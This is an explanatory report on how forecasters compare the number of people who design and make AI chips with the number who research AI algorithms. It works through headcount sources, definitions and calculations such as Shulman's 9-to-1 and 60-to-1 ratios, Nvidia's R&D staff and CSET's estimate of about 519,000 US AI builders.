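# How labour is allocated between AI hardware engineering and algorithm research

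## What is compared, and why forecasters compare it

Engineers and factory workers advance artificial intelligence (AI) by designing and making the computer chips it runs on, and researchers advance it by inventing algorithms, the methods by which AI systems learn. Far more people work on chips than on algorithms. Forecasters sometimes compare the two head counts and use the gap to argue about where AI progress comes from.

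The hardware workforce is the people who design, make or package chips used for AI, or who supply the equipment to make them. Algorithm researchers are people whose main work is developing new AI methods, rather than applying existing ones or selling products. The workforce ratio is the hardware workforce divided by the number of algorithm researchers. No official statistic counts either group this way, so every ratio depends on a choice about whom to include, and a ratio is nearly meaningless without its definitions, country, date and sources.

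### Three sources of growth

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI systems. Training is the long computation in which a system learns from data. A company that wants more compute can spend more money to buy more chips, or it can wait for better ones. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating) on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years.

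Its researchers can also get more from the same compute through algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same AI performance with less compute. In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, later revisited this measurement. Recent estimates for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show faster progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that put the halving time at between six and eight months. All such rates call for caution because, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), progress across successive models can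 look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

Effective compute puts the three sources into one quantity:

effective compute = money spent on chips × compute per unit of money × efficiency of the algorithms

Effective compute is the product of these terms, so their doublings add. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied how AI might speed up its own development, gave a rate for each term in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled in about two years, budgets for training large models in about six months, and the efficiency of algorithms in less than a year. That is half a doubling a year from better chips, two from spending and at least one from algorithms. The total is at least three and a half doublings, so on these figures effective compute grew at least elevenfold a year.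 At that minimum, spending accounted for over half of the doublings and better chips for a seventh. This matters for the workforce comparison because chip workers can contribute either by making chips better or by making more of them, and in 2023 chip purchases were growing much faster than chips were improving.

Scaling means improving AI by using more compute and data with broadly known methods. Forecasters often contrast it with understanding, which means finding out why AI methods work or fail and discovering new principles.

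None of the sources of growth is independent of the others, though. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, described several links between hardware and software:

- Faster hardware raises the performance a given algorithm can reach.
- Better software lets a developer spread one job over many more machines.
- For a fixed task, progress on either side saves time.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and so find better algorithms sooner.

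Shulman made the related point to Patel that a bigger model can get more out of each chip, which looks like a software improvement but requires buying the chips for a big training run. The findings in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggest that algorithmic gains may depend on scale and need ever more compute to appear. If so, a forecaster cannot neatly divide progress into one share from chip engineers and another from researchers.

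### The people behind one model

At OpenAI, the AI lab that released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, some researchers devise new training methods and test them in experiments, engineers turn the results into a full training run, and other staff build and sell products. Only the first group are algorithm researchers in the strict sense. Shulman made much the same distinction when he said that inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, "definitely counts", while tuning the data cleaning of one particular business probably does not.

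The training run took place in Microsoft's data centres, where technicians install and repair the servers and engineers look after power, cooling and the network. These workers don't design or make chips or invent AI methods, so they belong to neither side of the ratio, even though no large model could exist without them.

The chips came from Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories. Its engineers design the circuits and send the design files to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips. At TSMC, process engineers work out how to manufacture each new generation, while operators and technicians run the existing production lines. Packaging workers then mount the finished silicon and connect it to the rest of the system. The hardware also includes memory and high-bandwidth links. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists both, alongside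 chip fabrication, among the technologies that demand for AI is advancing.

TSMC in turn depends on equipment makers such as ASML, a Dutch company. ASML's engineers develop lithography machines, and its assembly staff build them. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

This whole chain involves both R&D labour, which produces new designs or methods, and production labour, which makes more of an existing product. Hardware needs a lot of production labour because every additional chip has to be manufactured. Software needs hardly any because, as Shulman pointed out to Patel, anyone who has the software can copy it freely. Some of the imbalance between the two workforces would therefore exist even if the world cared equally about new algorithms and new chips.

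### Shulman's figures of June 2023

Shulman went through this same chain in the interview and roughly estimated how many people work at each step. He did not calculate a ratio between the two sides in that passage. Calculating one requires turning phrases like "low tens of thousands" into numbers, as the last column here does.

| Organisation | Its work | Shulman's figure, June 2023 | Number assumed here |
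|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | designs AI chips | low tens of thousands | 20,000 |
| TSMC | makes chips | more than 70,000 | 70,000 |
| ASML and similar suppliers | equip chip factories | many more people, no number | left out |
| DeepMind | AI research | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI | AI research | a few hundred | 300 |
| Anthropic | AI research | fewer than OpenAI | 200 |
| AI research as a whole | AI research | thousands or tens of thousands | 10,000 |

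Nvidia and TSMC together come to 90,000 people. The three named labs come to 1,500:

90,000 ÷ 1,500 = 60

Against AI research as a whole, the result is much smaller:

90,000 ÷ 10,000 = 9

The same interview can therefore yield a ratio of 60 to 1 or 9 to 1 with an unchanged hardware number. The figure of 10,000 researchers is also only one reading of "thousands or tens of thousands". With 3,000 researchers the ratio would be 30 to 1, and with 30,000 it would be 3 to 1.

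The 9 to 1 ratio compares more similar groups than the 60 to 1 ratio does. TSMC's staff serve every company that buys advanced chips, so the 60 to 1 ratio compares an entire industry's suppliers with three of its customers. Both ratios are imprecise. Counting everyone at TSMC, including production workers and people making chips for phones, pushes the ratio up. Omitting ASML and treating everyone at the labs as a researcher push it down. All of these numbers are now out of date, so they are useful for showing how the calculation works but should not be used as a count of either workforce today.

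### Earlier versions of the comparison

Ten years before Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared the two kinds of effort in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using computer chess as his example and giving no head counts. He claimed that a chess player is better off with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, even though the enthusiasts who write chess programs put in little effort compared with "the vast effort Intel puts into creating better computer chips every year".

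*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) supports a weaker version of the claim. Katja Grace gathered records of improvement in areas that included chess, Go, factoring and machine learning, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Her estimates for chess were noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. On her evidence, a small group of programmers roughly kept pace with the chip industry but did not clearly beat it.

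The chess example also has a flaw that every later version shares. It counts all of Intel's engineering as effort on chess, but Intel's chips went into office computers, servers and much else, and chess benefited only incidentally. A like-for-like comparison would count only a small part of Intel's work. The equivalent correction for AI is the AI share, the fraction of a workforce's effort that counts as serving AI.

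Shulman's interest in the subject predates the interview. In October 2010 he and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on the implications of a "software-limited singularity", where "singularity" means a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Sandberg summarised the talk the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They were responding to people who expected cheap, fast processors to lead fairly directly to human-level AI. Whether hardware or software will hold AI back is a related question, but it does not involve comparing the two workforces.

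Shulman also told Patel that about ten years earlier, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, he had done an analysis "using data mainly from Intel and the large semiconductor fabricators". He described it as an early version of a well-known study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which, as the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) explains, looked at how many researchers it takes to keep Moore's law going. No published copy of Shulman's analysis has been found. This may be deliberate, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that MIRI would send its research on such questions to a private mailing list first. Shulman described an analysis of labour and progress within the chip industry. It is not known whether he also counted algorithm researchers at the time, or who first expressed the two workforces as a ratio.

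Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick (2014) made one of the first serious attempts to measure the size of AI research. They wanted to predict AI progress rather than compare research with hardware engineering, and they thought that funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" were better guides to progress than the passage of time. By most of their measures, AI research was about a tenth the size of computer science research, but the estimates ranged widely: 8 percent by membership of two professional societies, 16 percent by number of authors, and 63 percent by number of organisations. They noted that when both numbers in a ratio come from one source, its errors partly cancel. This usually doesn't happen when comparing chip workers with algorithm researchers, because the two numbers come from different sources with different errors.

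### What forecasters want to know

People bring three different questions to a workforce ratio, and tend to slide from one to another.

The simplest reason to compare head counts is to see where effort goes. Brundage argued that forecasters of AI progress should assess the scale and quality of the human effort behind new algorithms, and a head count is a first step. It also gives a baseline for forecasts in which AI systems take over the research. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers now. But people are only part of the effort. Shulman recalled that DeepMind had once spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments, and added that spending in the field had more recently shifted heavily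 towards compute. If a lab doubles its experiments without hiring anyone, it puts more effort into algorithms without changing the ratio of hardware engineers to algorithm researchers.

A donor or a government is more likely to ask where one more worker would add most. The ratio of existing workers does not answer this. A workforce might be small because everyone has overlooked it, or because more people would get in each other's way. Yudkowsky noted that Intel, which spent around 17 percent of sales on research and development, could with difficulty have doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, but had not. He inferred that Intel expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones, so extra people could not make them all at once. Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. An additional algorithm researcher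 also has a timing advantage that head counts do not measure, because a better algorithm can run at once on chips that companies already own, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards.

The last question is whether the field favours scaling over understanding. A ratio of nine chip workers to every researcher would show that it does only if chip work amounted to scaling and algorithm research to understanding. The second assumption is doubtful even on Shulman's own examples. The software innovations he listed to Patel included "chinchilla scaling", a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data, and "flash attention", a faster way of carrying out one of the transformer's main operations. Both are algorithm research, but they mainly make scaling more efficient.

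## Counting the people who develop and make AI hardware

Shulman's hardware figures were rough staff totals for a few large companies. A more careful count begins with a published workforce figure and cuts it down to the labour that serves AI. The forecaster chooses a country or the world, chooses the stages of the supply chain, separates R&D labour from production labour, and then applies an AI share:

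hardware labour for AI = workers in the chosen place and stages × R&D fraction × AI share

Setting the R&D fraction to one counts production labour as well. The AI share comes last because it differs between groups of workers. For example, most of a company's designers may work on AI chips while most of its suppliers' factory lines make phone chips. The result is in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount of time divided among several people.

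### One country or the whole world

AI chips pass through many countries before they reach a data centre. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung make Nvidia's wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories print chips. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products. Most of this supply chain is in Asia, so a count of American workers leaves out most of the people who make the chips that American labs use. For questions about AI progress in general, the count should include workers worldwide.

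A count limited to one country can use much better data. The United States publishes chip employment every month, with written definitions. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* (2026) has annual figures back to 1987 for the narrowest official class. A national count also suits a question about national policy, provided that the algorithm researchers in the ratio work in the same country.

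National trends can mislead about the total effort that goes into chips, because the industry grew mostly outside the United States. The same series fell by about a third, from 293,400 jobs in 2001 to 194,200 in 2025. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, put the American share of the world's front-end fabrication, the stage at which factories build circuits on the wafer, at about 37 percent in 1990 and 12 percent in 2023.

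A frequently repeated estimate puts the semiconductor industry's worldwide workforce at more than two million in 2021. Shein (2023), in *Semiconductor industry's growing talent shortage*, credited the figure to the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's *The global semiconductor talent shortage* describes the total as an estimate and gives neither a source nor a method. Deloitte also says that the industry earned about $275,000 per worker in 2021, but this is $550 billion of revenue divided by the same two million workers, so it can't confirm the head count.

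The estimate is also easy to misdate. Deloitte's page has no date, but it gives 2022 sales as a forecast, which suggests it was written in late 2022. Deloitte and the Global Semiconductor Alliance's *Semiconductor talent transformation study* cites the page as a 2024 publication, so anyone who follows that citation could present a 2021 estimate as a 2024 one. The two million figure is still usable as an order of magnitude if it is given with its year and a warning that nobody outside Deloitte can check it.

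### Which stages of the supply chain

To count the people who improve chips, a forecaster should include chip designers, developers of design software and factory equipment, and engineers who work out new manufacturing processes. To count the people who supply the world's compute, the forecaster should add those who run the factories and package the chips. Deloitte puts assembly, testing and packaging at about 15 percent of the world's chip workforce, or some 300,000 people if the total is two million. Leaving out packaging workers would be a serious mistake for AI, because AI processors need their memory mounted very close by. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, AI products compete with other chips for packaging capacity as well as for wafers.

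American sources define the industry very differently. The narrow official class covers semiconductors and closely related devices. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing* (2026) uses the next broader class, which adds other electronic components. Its *All Employees, Computer and Electronic Product Manufacturing* (2026) uses the widest, which covers computers and electronic products of every kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade association, publishes its own total in *Semiconductors Power the Modern World*.

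| Source | Coverage in the United States | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | semiconductors and related devices | 2025 | 194,200 jobs |
| Karsten and Koslosky | chip fabrication, and the machinery for it | 2023 | 236,000 workers |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | direct employment in the chip industry | undated | more than 338,000 people |
| U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | semiconductors and other electronic components | February 2026 | 367,500 employees |
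| U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics | all computer and electronic products | August 2026 | 998,500 employees |

The largest number is five times the smallest, and an article could describe any of the five as "US chip workers" or similar. The two wide official classes include too many people who don't work on chips. The narrow class is the cleanest measure of chip manufacturing and is good for tracking trends, but it covers only manufacturing, and much of the work on AI chips happens in companies that own no factory.

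The Semiconductor Industry Association's count comes closest to the hardware workforce as defined here. Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a staffing firm's summary, describes the count as covering both manufacturing and design, and cites a slightly higher figure of 345,000 from the association's 2025 factbook. However, a trade association has reasons to want a large number. The association adds 1.9 million "additional" American jobs that the industry supports, and advertises the total of more than 2.2 million. Estimates of this kind include jobs that exist because chip workers and their suppliers spend their wages, and those jobs don't belong in a workforce ratio. The total is also easy to confuse with Deloitte's two million, which counts direct employees worldwide.

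Annual reports can be used to count workers without relying on industry classes. They give a company's total staff across all countries on a stated date, and sometimes the number who work in research and development. Nvidia had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries when its fiscal year 2026 ended in January 2026.

Company headcounts need some adjustment before they can be added up, because each company is at a different point in the supply chain and nearly all of them sell to customers outside AI.

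| Company | Part in the chain | What to correct in its staff total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | designs AI processors | sales and office staff; software engineers |
| AMD | designs competing processors | designers of chips for PCs and games |
| Broadcom | designs networking and other chips | staff on products outside AI |
| TSMC | makes chips that others design | production workers; chips for phones and cars |
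| Samsung's chip division | makes memory, and wafers for others | the rest of Samsung, which makes phones and appliances |
| SK Hynix | makes memory | production workers; memory for phones and PCs |
| ASML | makes lithography machines | assembly staff; machines for non-AI chips |
| Synopsys, Cadence | write chip-design software | work for customers outside AI |

A company total that includes production workers should not be added directly to Nvidia's 31,000 R&D staff, because the sum would include non-developers at one company but exclude them at Nvidia.

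### Separating development from production

Hardware R&D labour is directly comparable to algorithm research labour. The count should also include production labour when the question is how much work goes into supplying compute. The best approach is to calculate totals with and without production labour, and label each one.

Nvidia outsources its manufacturing, but its R&D headcount still includes many people who do not design hardware. The company reports 42,000 employees, with 31,000 (74 percent) in research and development and 11,000 in sales, marketing, operations and administration. In the same report, it says that more than half of its engineers work on software. If "engineers" means roughly the R&D staff, fewer than 15,500 of them design hardware.

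Whether to count the rest as hardware workers is a judgement call. A chip is of little use without the software that lets programmers run calculations on it, so it is reasonable to include the people who write that software. Nvidia also develops AI models, including a family called Nemotron. Researchers who invent new methods for those models belong on the algorithm side of the ratio, but Nvidia doesn't publish how many there are. Its hardware R&D headcount therefore has a lower bound somewhere below 15,500 and an upper bound a little below 31,000, before adjusting for the share of that work that goes to AI.

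R&D labour is harder to count in factories. Karsten and Koslosky report that scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fabrication workforce, with technicians and operators as the other main group of technical staff. If the same fraction held for all 236,000 workers in fabrication and its machinery, there would be about 92,000 scientists and engineers. That figure is better read as an upper limit on R&D labour than as an estimate, because many process engineers work on fixing faults in existing production lines rather than developing new products. However, some technicians work on development lines, and the figure leaves them out. Job titles and degrees are not enough to separate R&D from other work, and companies don't publish the time records that would be.

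Forecasters who have only a manufacturing firm's total headcount can try a range of percentages, say 10 to 39 percent, and state that the lower end is an assumption. For 236,000 workers, this gives 24,000 to 92,000.

### Applying an AI share

No company publishes a breakdown of its staff by what their products are used for, so forecasters estimate the share working on AI from a proxy such as sales. The choice of proxy affects the estimate more than all the other steps combined.

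Deloitte provides most of the inputs for a worldwide calculation. It forecasts about $500 billion of AI chip sales in 2026, out of $975 billion for all chips. AI chips would therefore account for about 51 percent of the industry's revenue.

Counting chips gives a very different result. Deloitte estimates that the industry makes about 20 million AI chips a year, compared with 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. The average chip sells for 74 cents, and most are simple parts. Deloitte puts the AI share at roughly 0.2 percent, but its own figures give 0.002 percent.

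Wafers are a better measure of how busy the factories are. According to a Deloitte note, a leading AI chip maker has secured about 800,000 wafers for its main chip in 2026, gets about 20 chips from each, and has roughly 80 percent of the market. If its competitors get a similar number of chips from each wafer, all AI chips need about one million wafers. AI's share of wafer production is that number divided by the world's annual wafer output, converted to the same wafer size. The table uses 100 million for world output, which is a round placeholder and not a measurement, so the share is 1 percent. With 50 million, it would be 2 percent.

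| Basis | Calculation | AI share | Applied to 2 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 billion ÷ $975 billion | 51 percent | about 1 million |
| Wafers | 1 million ÷ 100 million (assumed) | 1 percent | 20,000 |
| Number of chips | 20 million ÷ 1.05 trillion | 0.002 percent | 38 |

The last column applies shares for 2025 and 2026 to a workforce estimate for 2021, so it shows only how widely the estimates vary. They range from a few dozen people working on AI hardware to a million, depending on the basis used.

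The estimate of 38 people is far too low, since Nvidia alone has thousands of chip designers. Estimating labour by the number of chips assumes that a huge AI processor takes as much work as a 74-cent part, which isn't true at any stage of the industry.

The revenue figure is also a poor guide to labour, though less obviously, because AI chips carry high margins. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026), or $5.1 million per employee, nearly 19 times the industry average that Deloitte gave for 2021. Some of that money goes to suppliers, whose workers make the chips, but a good part is profit. Prices can also change much faster than employment. Deloitte reports that prices of ordinary computer memory rose about fourfold between September and November 2025, and memory makers are very unlikely to have quadrupled their staff in that time.

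The aggregate figures for 2025 show the same pattern. Deloitte expected worldwide chip revenue to rise 22 percent that year and wafer shipments only 5.4 percent. Employment in the narrow American class fell by about 5 percent. The 2025 sales total used as the denominator also differs between sources. Deloitte used $772 billion, while *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) later gave $795.6 billion.

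Wafer counts are the best of the three measures for production workers, whose workload depends on how many wafers they process. Deloitte reasons similarly when it predicts that a slump in AI chips would have relatively little effect on chip factories and toolmakers. But the figure of one million wafers is too low, because it leaves out the wafers for the memory that sits beside each AI processor. It also counts a wafer of the most advanced chips the same as a wafer of simple ones, although the advanced wafer needs many more processing steps. The AI share is only a world average, and it must be far above 1 percent on TSMC's most advanced lines.

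For designers, a company's revenue mix is the most sensible guide, since managers tend to put engineers on the products that earn the most. Fortune reports that data centres brought in $197.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, which is 91 percent of the total. Applying that share to Nvidia's 31,000 R&D staff gives about 28,000 people working on AI hardware. The division is a bit artificial, because Nvidia describes its products for games, cars and data centres as sharing one underlying architecture, so much of its design work serves all of them. That could justify counting all of the R&D staff. However, data centres also run scientific simulations and other work that isn't AI, which would lower the estimate.

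Each group of workers should therefore get its own percentage, because a single percentage for the whole hardware workforce will be too low for Nvidia's designers or too high for operators at an older factory, and usually both.

### People counted twice, and people missed

Contractors can be counted twice or missed. When an equipment maker stations its engineers inside a customer's factory, counts of the people on site and of the equipment maker's staff will both include them. When a chip company hires through an agency, its annual report may leave those workers out. Official statistics also double-count, to a lesser extent. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs in its narrow series, so a person with jobs at two workplaces appears twice. It is safest to build a total from one type of source and use the other only as a check.

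Many chip designers work at companies whose main business isn't chips. Nvidia lists Google's owner, Alphabet, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu, among competitors whose internal teams design hardware and software for AI. OpenAI has also advertised for chip engineers. Industry statistics sort workplaces by their main business, so a person who designs processors at Amazon is probably counted under retail, cloud services or software. A count based on a list of semiconductor companies would also miss these people.

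This gap matters more for AI than for chips in general, because these teams work almost entirely on AI processors, so nearly all of their members would count. A forecaster could look for them in job advertisements or professional profiles, or add an allowance for them. If the allowance is a guess, it should be a separate line in the calculation so that readers can change it.

Staff who serve products outside AI are the biggest source of overcounting, and applying the AI share is meant to remove them. But if a forecaster has already restricted TSMC's staff to the lines that make AI chips, also applying a worldwide AI share would remove the non-AI staff twice.

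### Data-centre, construction and power workers

The ratio as defined here excludes data-centre staff, but some counts include them. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* counts data-centre engineers and technicians as AI hardware workers, along with the people who design, make and package chips. The report was written to assess whether American universities train enough people for the AI industry, and for that purpose a shortage of data-centre engineers matters as much as a shortage of chip designers.

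The council left out power and construction workers, although it called electric power "an essential and scarce input". It did so because it sorted workers by university degree, a method that suits those industries badly. That methodological reason doesn't settle whether their labour counts.

In 2024 the United States had 412,000 workers in the electric power industry and 923,000 in non-residential building construction, together almost seven times the number of jobs in the narrow chip class. Nearly all of them serve homes, shops, offices and hospitals, so including them all would greatly overstate the number of people who develop and make AI hardware.

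For power, the count can be scaled down to the workers who serve data centres. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, so if labour is proportional to electricity, about 18,000 of the 412,000 power workers served them. The council cites projections that data centres will use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, which would mean 28,000 to 49,000 workers if the workforce stayed the same size. These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email and video, so the number for AI is smaller still.

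The number of construction workers also depends on when they are counted. Karsten and Koslosky call the present wave of American chip-factory building a massive but temporary boom. Suppose 3,000 people spend three years building a factory that then runs for 20 years. A head count would show 3,000 workers during construction and none afterwards. Their 9,000 years of work average 450 full-time equivalents for each year the factory operates.

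Estimates of construction jobs are fairly modest. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, reports an estimate that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, created 15,000 to 16,000 direct jobs in the chip industry and 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries such as construction. Even so, Karsten and Koslosky mention reports that projects in Arizona and Ohio were delayed because they lacked electricians and pipefitters with the right experience.

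A ratio comparing hardware development with algorithm development should exclude power workers, construction workers and data-centre staff. Including them would require similar additions on the algorithm side, starting with the labs' office and support staff. An estimate of how much human labour goes into scaling should include them on a separate line for infrastructure, counting only the share of their work that serves AI. Readers can then see how much of the total comes from people who design or make chips and how much from people who build, power and run data centres.

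## Counting the people who research AI algorithms

A forecaster who looks up the number of American AI workers can find figures from about 220,000 to nearly 28 million. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of an AI worker. The sources count four groups, each in principle a part of the one before:

- everyone with AI skills, including people who only use AI tools in their jobs
- people who build AI systems, including engineers who adapt existing methods
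- people who publish or patent in AI
- people who develop new methods at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models

Everyone in the last group is an algorithm researcher. Universities and other companies employ algorithm researchers too, so the total is between the sizes of the third and fourth groups.

### People with AI skills

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used to count AI workers by occupation alone. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) applied that method to current data and counted nearly 28 million people in the United States, about a sixth of everyone employed there. The method counts everyone in an occupation, even if few of them work on AI. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita argue that it mixes people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose jobs AI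 may change.

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) has a much smaller figure for a much larger area: about 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide in September 2025. Interface, a European think tank, started from data on 616 million people that the company Revelio Labs had compiled, mainly from public professional profiles. A language model then read the profiles and sorted people into three tiers:

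- Tier 0 is non-technical staff in the AI industry, and people in other fields who have shown an interest in AI.
- Tier 1 is software and data professionals, who may use simple machine learning but don't develop advanced AI systems.
- Tier 2 is people whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks.

Algorithm researchers should all be in Tier 2, along with many people who only apply existing methods. Germany has nearly 25,000 people in Tier 0, over 75,000 in Tier 1 and over 17,000 in Tier 2, so Tier 2 is about 15 percent of the total, compared with 14 percent in San Francisco. If those shares held everywhere, Tier 2 would have around 230,000 people worldwide. That estimate is probably too high, because India has the most people of any country in Tiers 0 and 1.

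The language model also classified only 80 of 100 test profiles correctly. Interface considers its national totals more reliable than its individual classifications, which is reasonable if the errors roughly cancel, but they may not for Tier 2, which is much smaller than the other two tiers. If the model wrongly put one in twenty of Germany's Tier 0 and Tier 1 workers in Tier 2, about 5,000 of the 17,000 people counted there wouldn't belong.

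China's domestic workforce is the biggest omission, because few people in China use the professional networks that supply the data. Interface cites other research suggesting that cities like Beijing and Shanghai have tech talent pools of more than 500,000 people. Those pools include tech workers of all kinds, so a forecaster can't simply add them to the 1.6 million.

### People who build AI systems

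Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita replaced CSET's old method with a narrower one. They count jobs that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This work covers designing, training, adjusting and deploying models, and writing the software around them. They include project managers whose jobs contribute directly to it.

To apply the definition, they built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and ran it on job postings:

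1. Experts read 1,023 postings and labelled 230 of them as AI development jobs.
2. The researchers wrote more than 60 rough rules for recognising such jobs. One rule accepted any posting with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", and others put a question to a language model.
3. Software combined the results of these rules into provisional labels for 50,000 postings, and the researchers trained the classifier on them.
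4. They ran the classifier on all 484.6 million American postings in their data from January 2010 to February 2026.

The classifier picked out 1.6 million postings, or 0.3 percent of the total. (The match with Interface's 1.6 million people is a coincidence.) Of these postings, 331,445 were from 2025, which is 0.8 percent of that year's postings.

To estimate the number of people from job postings, the researchers multiplied each occupation's total employment by the share of its postings that were for AI development. An occupation with 100,000 workers and half its postings for AI development would add 50,000 people to the count. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of American workers.

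This step assumes that people already in an occupation do the same mix of work as the people employers now want to hire. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. In a growing field it probably makes the estimate too high, because new vacancies are more often for AI work while many existing staff still do older kinds of work.

The classifier's published error rates are good but hard to apply to the 519,000. The researchers tested it on 108 postings, 45 of which experts had labelled as AI development. (One table in the study gives 63, but the error rates only fit 45.) It found 43 of the 45, a recall of 95.6 percent. It also wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63, so 43 of the 50 postings it accepted were correct, a precision of 86 percent. With only 50 accepted postings, sampling error alone means the true precision could be anywhere from about 74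 to 93 percent.

A more serious problem is that AI jobs made up 42 percent of the test postings but well under 1 percent of the full data. The classifier must have had a far lower false alarm rate on the full data than in the test, because at the test rate it would have accepted over 50 million ordinary postings. But even one false alarm per thousand ordinary postings would produce about 480,000 wrongly accepted postings, or 30 percent of the 1.6 million. The 86 percent therefore can't be used as the margin of error on the workforce estimate.

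For the workforce ratio, the 519,000 figure is best treated as a generous upper limit on the number of algorithm researchers employed in the United States. Its most common occupations are data scientist and data engineer, and it includes many managers. Most of these people apply known methods.

### People who publish or patent in AI

Another approach is to identify people through their visible output, such as research, datasets and new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses data collected this way by a company called Zeki. In 2025 Zeki found 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000.

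The report calls these people "AI authors and inventors" in its main text and "AI researchers and developers" in its summary. The first name is more accurate, because the second makes the figure sound like a count of everyone who builds AI systems, which is what CSET's figure of 519,000 is meant to be. The two totals are almost equal, but one covers a single country and the other covers 21.

A count based on output leaves out people who have only added "AI" to an online profile, but it still includes many who do applied work. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialities, so the count can include a medical researcher who publishes a paper on using an existing type of network to find tumours. In South Korea, 20 percent of the people identified specialise in hardware, chip circuits and connected devices. Some of them probably belong to the hardware workforce, so a forecaster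 who uses this count should check that they aren't counted as both hardware engineers and algorithm researchers.

The count also misses people whose work stays secret. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90 percent of 2025's notable AI models. Epoch AI selects these models for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. Of the 95 models, 80 were released without their training code. A researcher at one of these companies may invent an important method without leaving any public record of it.

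China is missing here too, which is a large gap. According to the same report, China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

No source gives the fraction of the 523,000 authors and inventors who are algorithm researchers, meaning people who mainly develop new methods. If it were between 5 and 20 percent, the 21 countries would have between 26,000 and 105,000 algorithm researchers. Both percentages are guesses, and other people could defend different ones.

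### Why the counts don't fit inside one another

The four definitions are nested, but the counts come from different data and don't always shrink as the definition narrows.

| Source | Whom it counts | Date | United States | Germany | All countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, older method | everyone in AI-related occupations | March 2026 | nearly 28 million | – | – |
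| Interface, all tiers | people with AI skills or an interest in AI | September 2025 | – | about 117,000 | 1.6 million |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, new method | people who build AI systems | March 2026 | 519,000 | – | – |
| Interface, Tier 2 | people who develop, apply or research deep learning | September 2025 | – | over 17,000 | about 230,000 (extrapolated) |
| Stanford HAI | people with visible AI output | 2025 | 220,520 | 48,520 | about 523,000 |

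The American figures get smaller as expected. In Germany, though, the count of authors and inventors is nearly three times that of people whose jobs involve deep learning. This is probably because a professor, doctoral student or doctor can publish on AI while holding a job that Interface's model would put in a lower tier or leave out. AI also includes methods other than deep learning.

A forecaster would therefore do better to pick the one source whose definition fits the question and use the others to check the order of magnitude. Subtracting Stanford HAI's count of authors from Interface's total, for example, doesn't give the number of builders who don't publish.

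### Staff totals at frontier labs

Labs employ the people who best fit the strict definition, but they rarely publish figures for them. The most convenient public source is Epoch AI's database of AI companies, which has 51 staff counts. Each record gives the date, source and confidence rating of the count, and whether it covers the full company or one division. For example, OpenAI's record for 2016 gives a count of 52 people, taken from its nonprofit tax filing.

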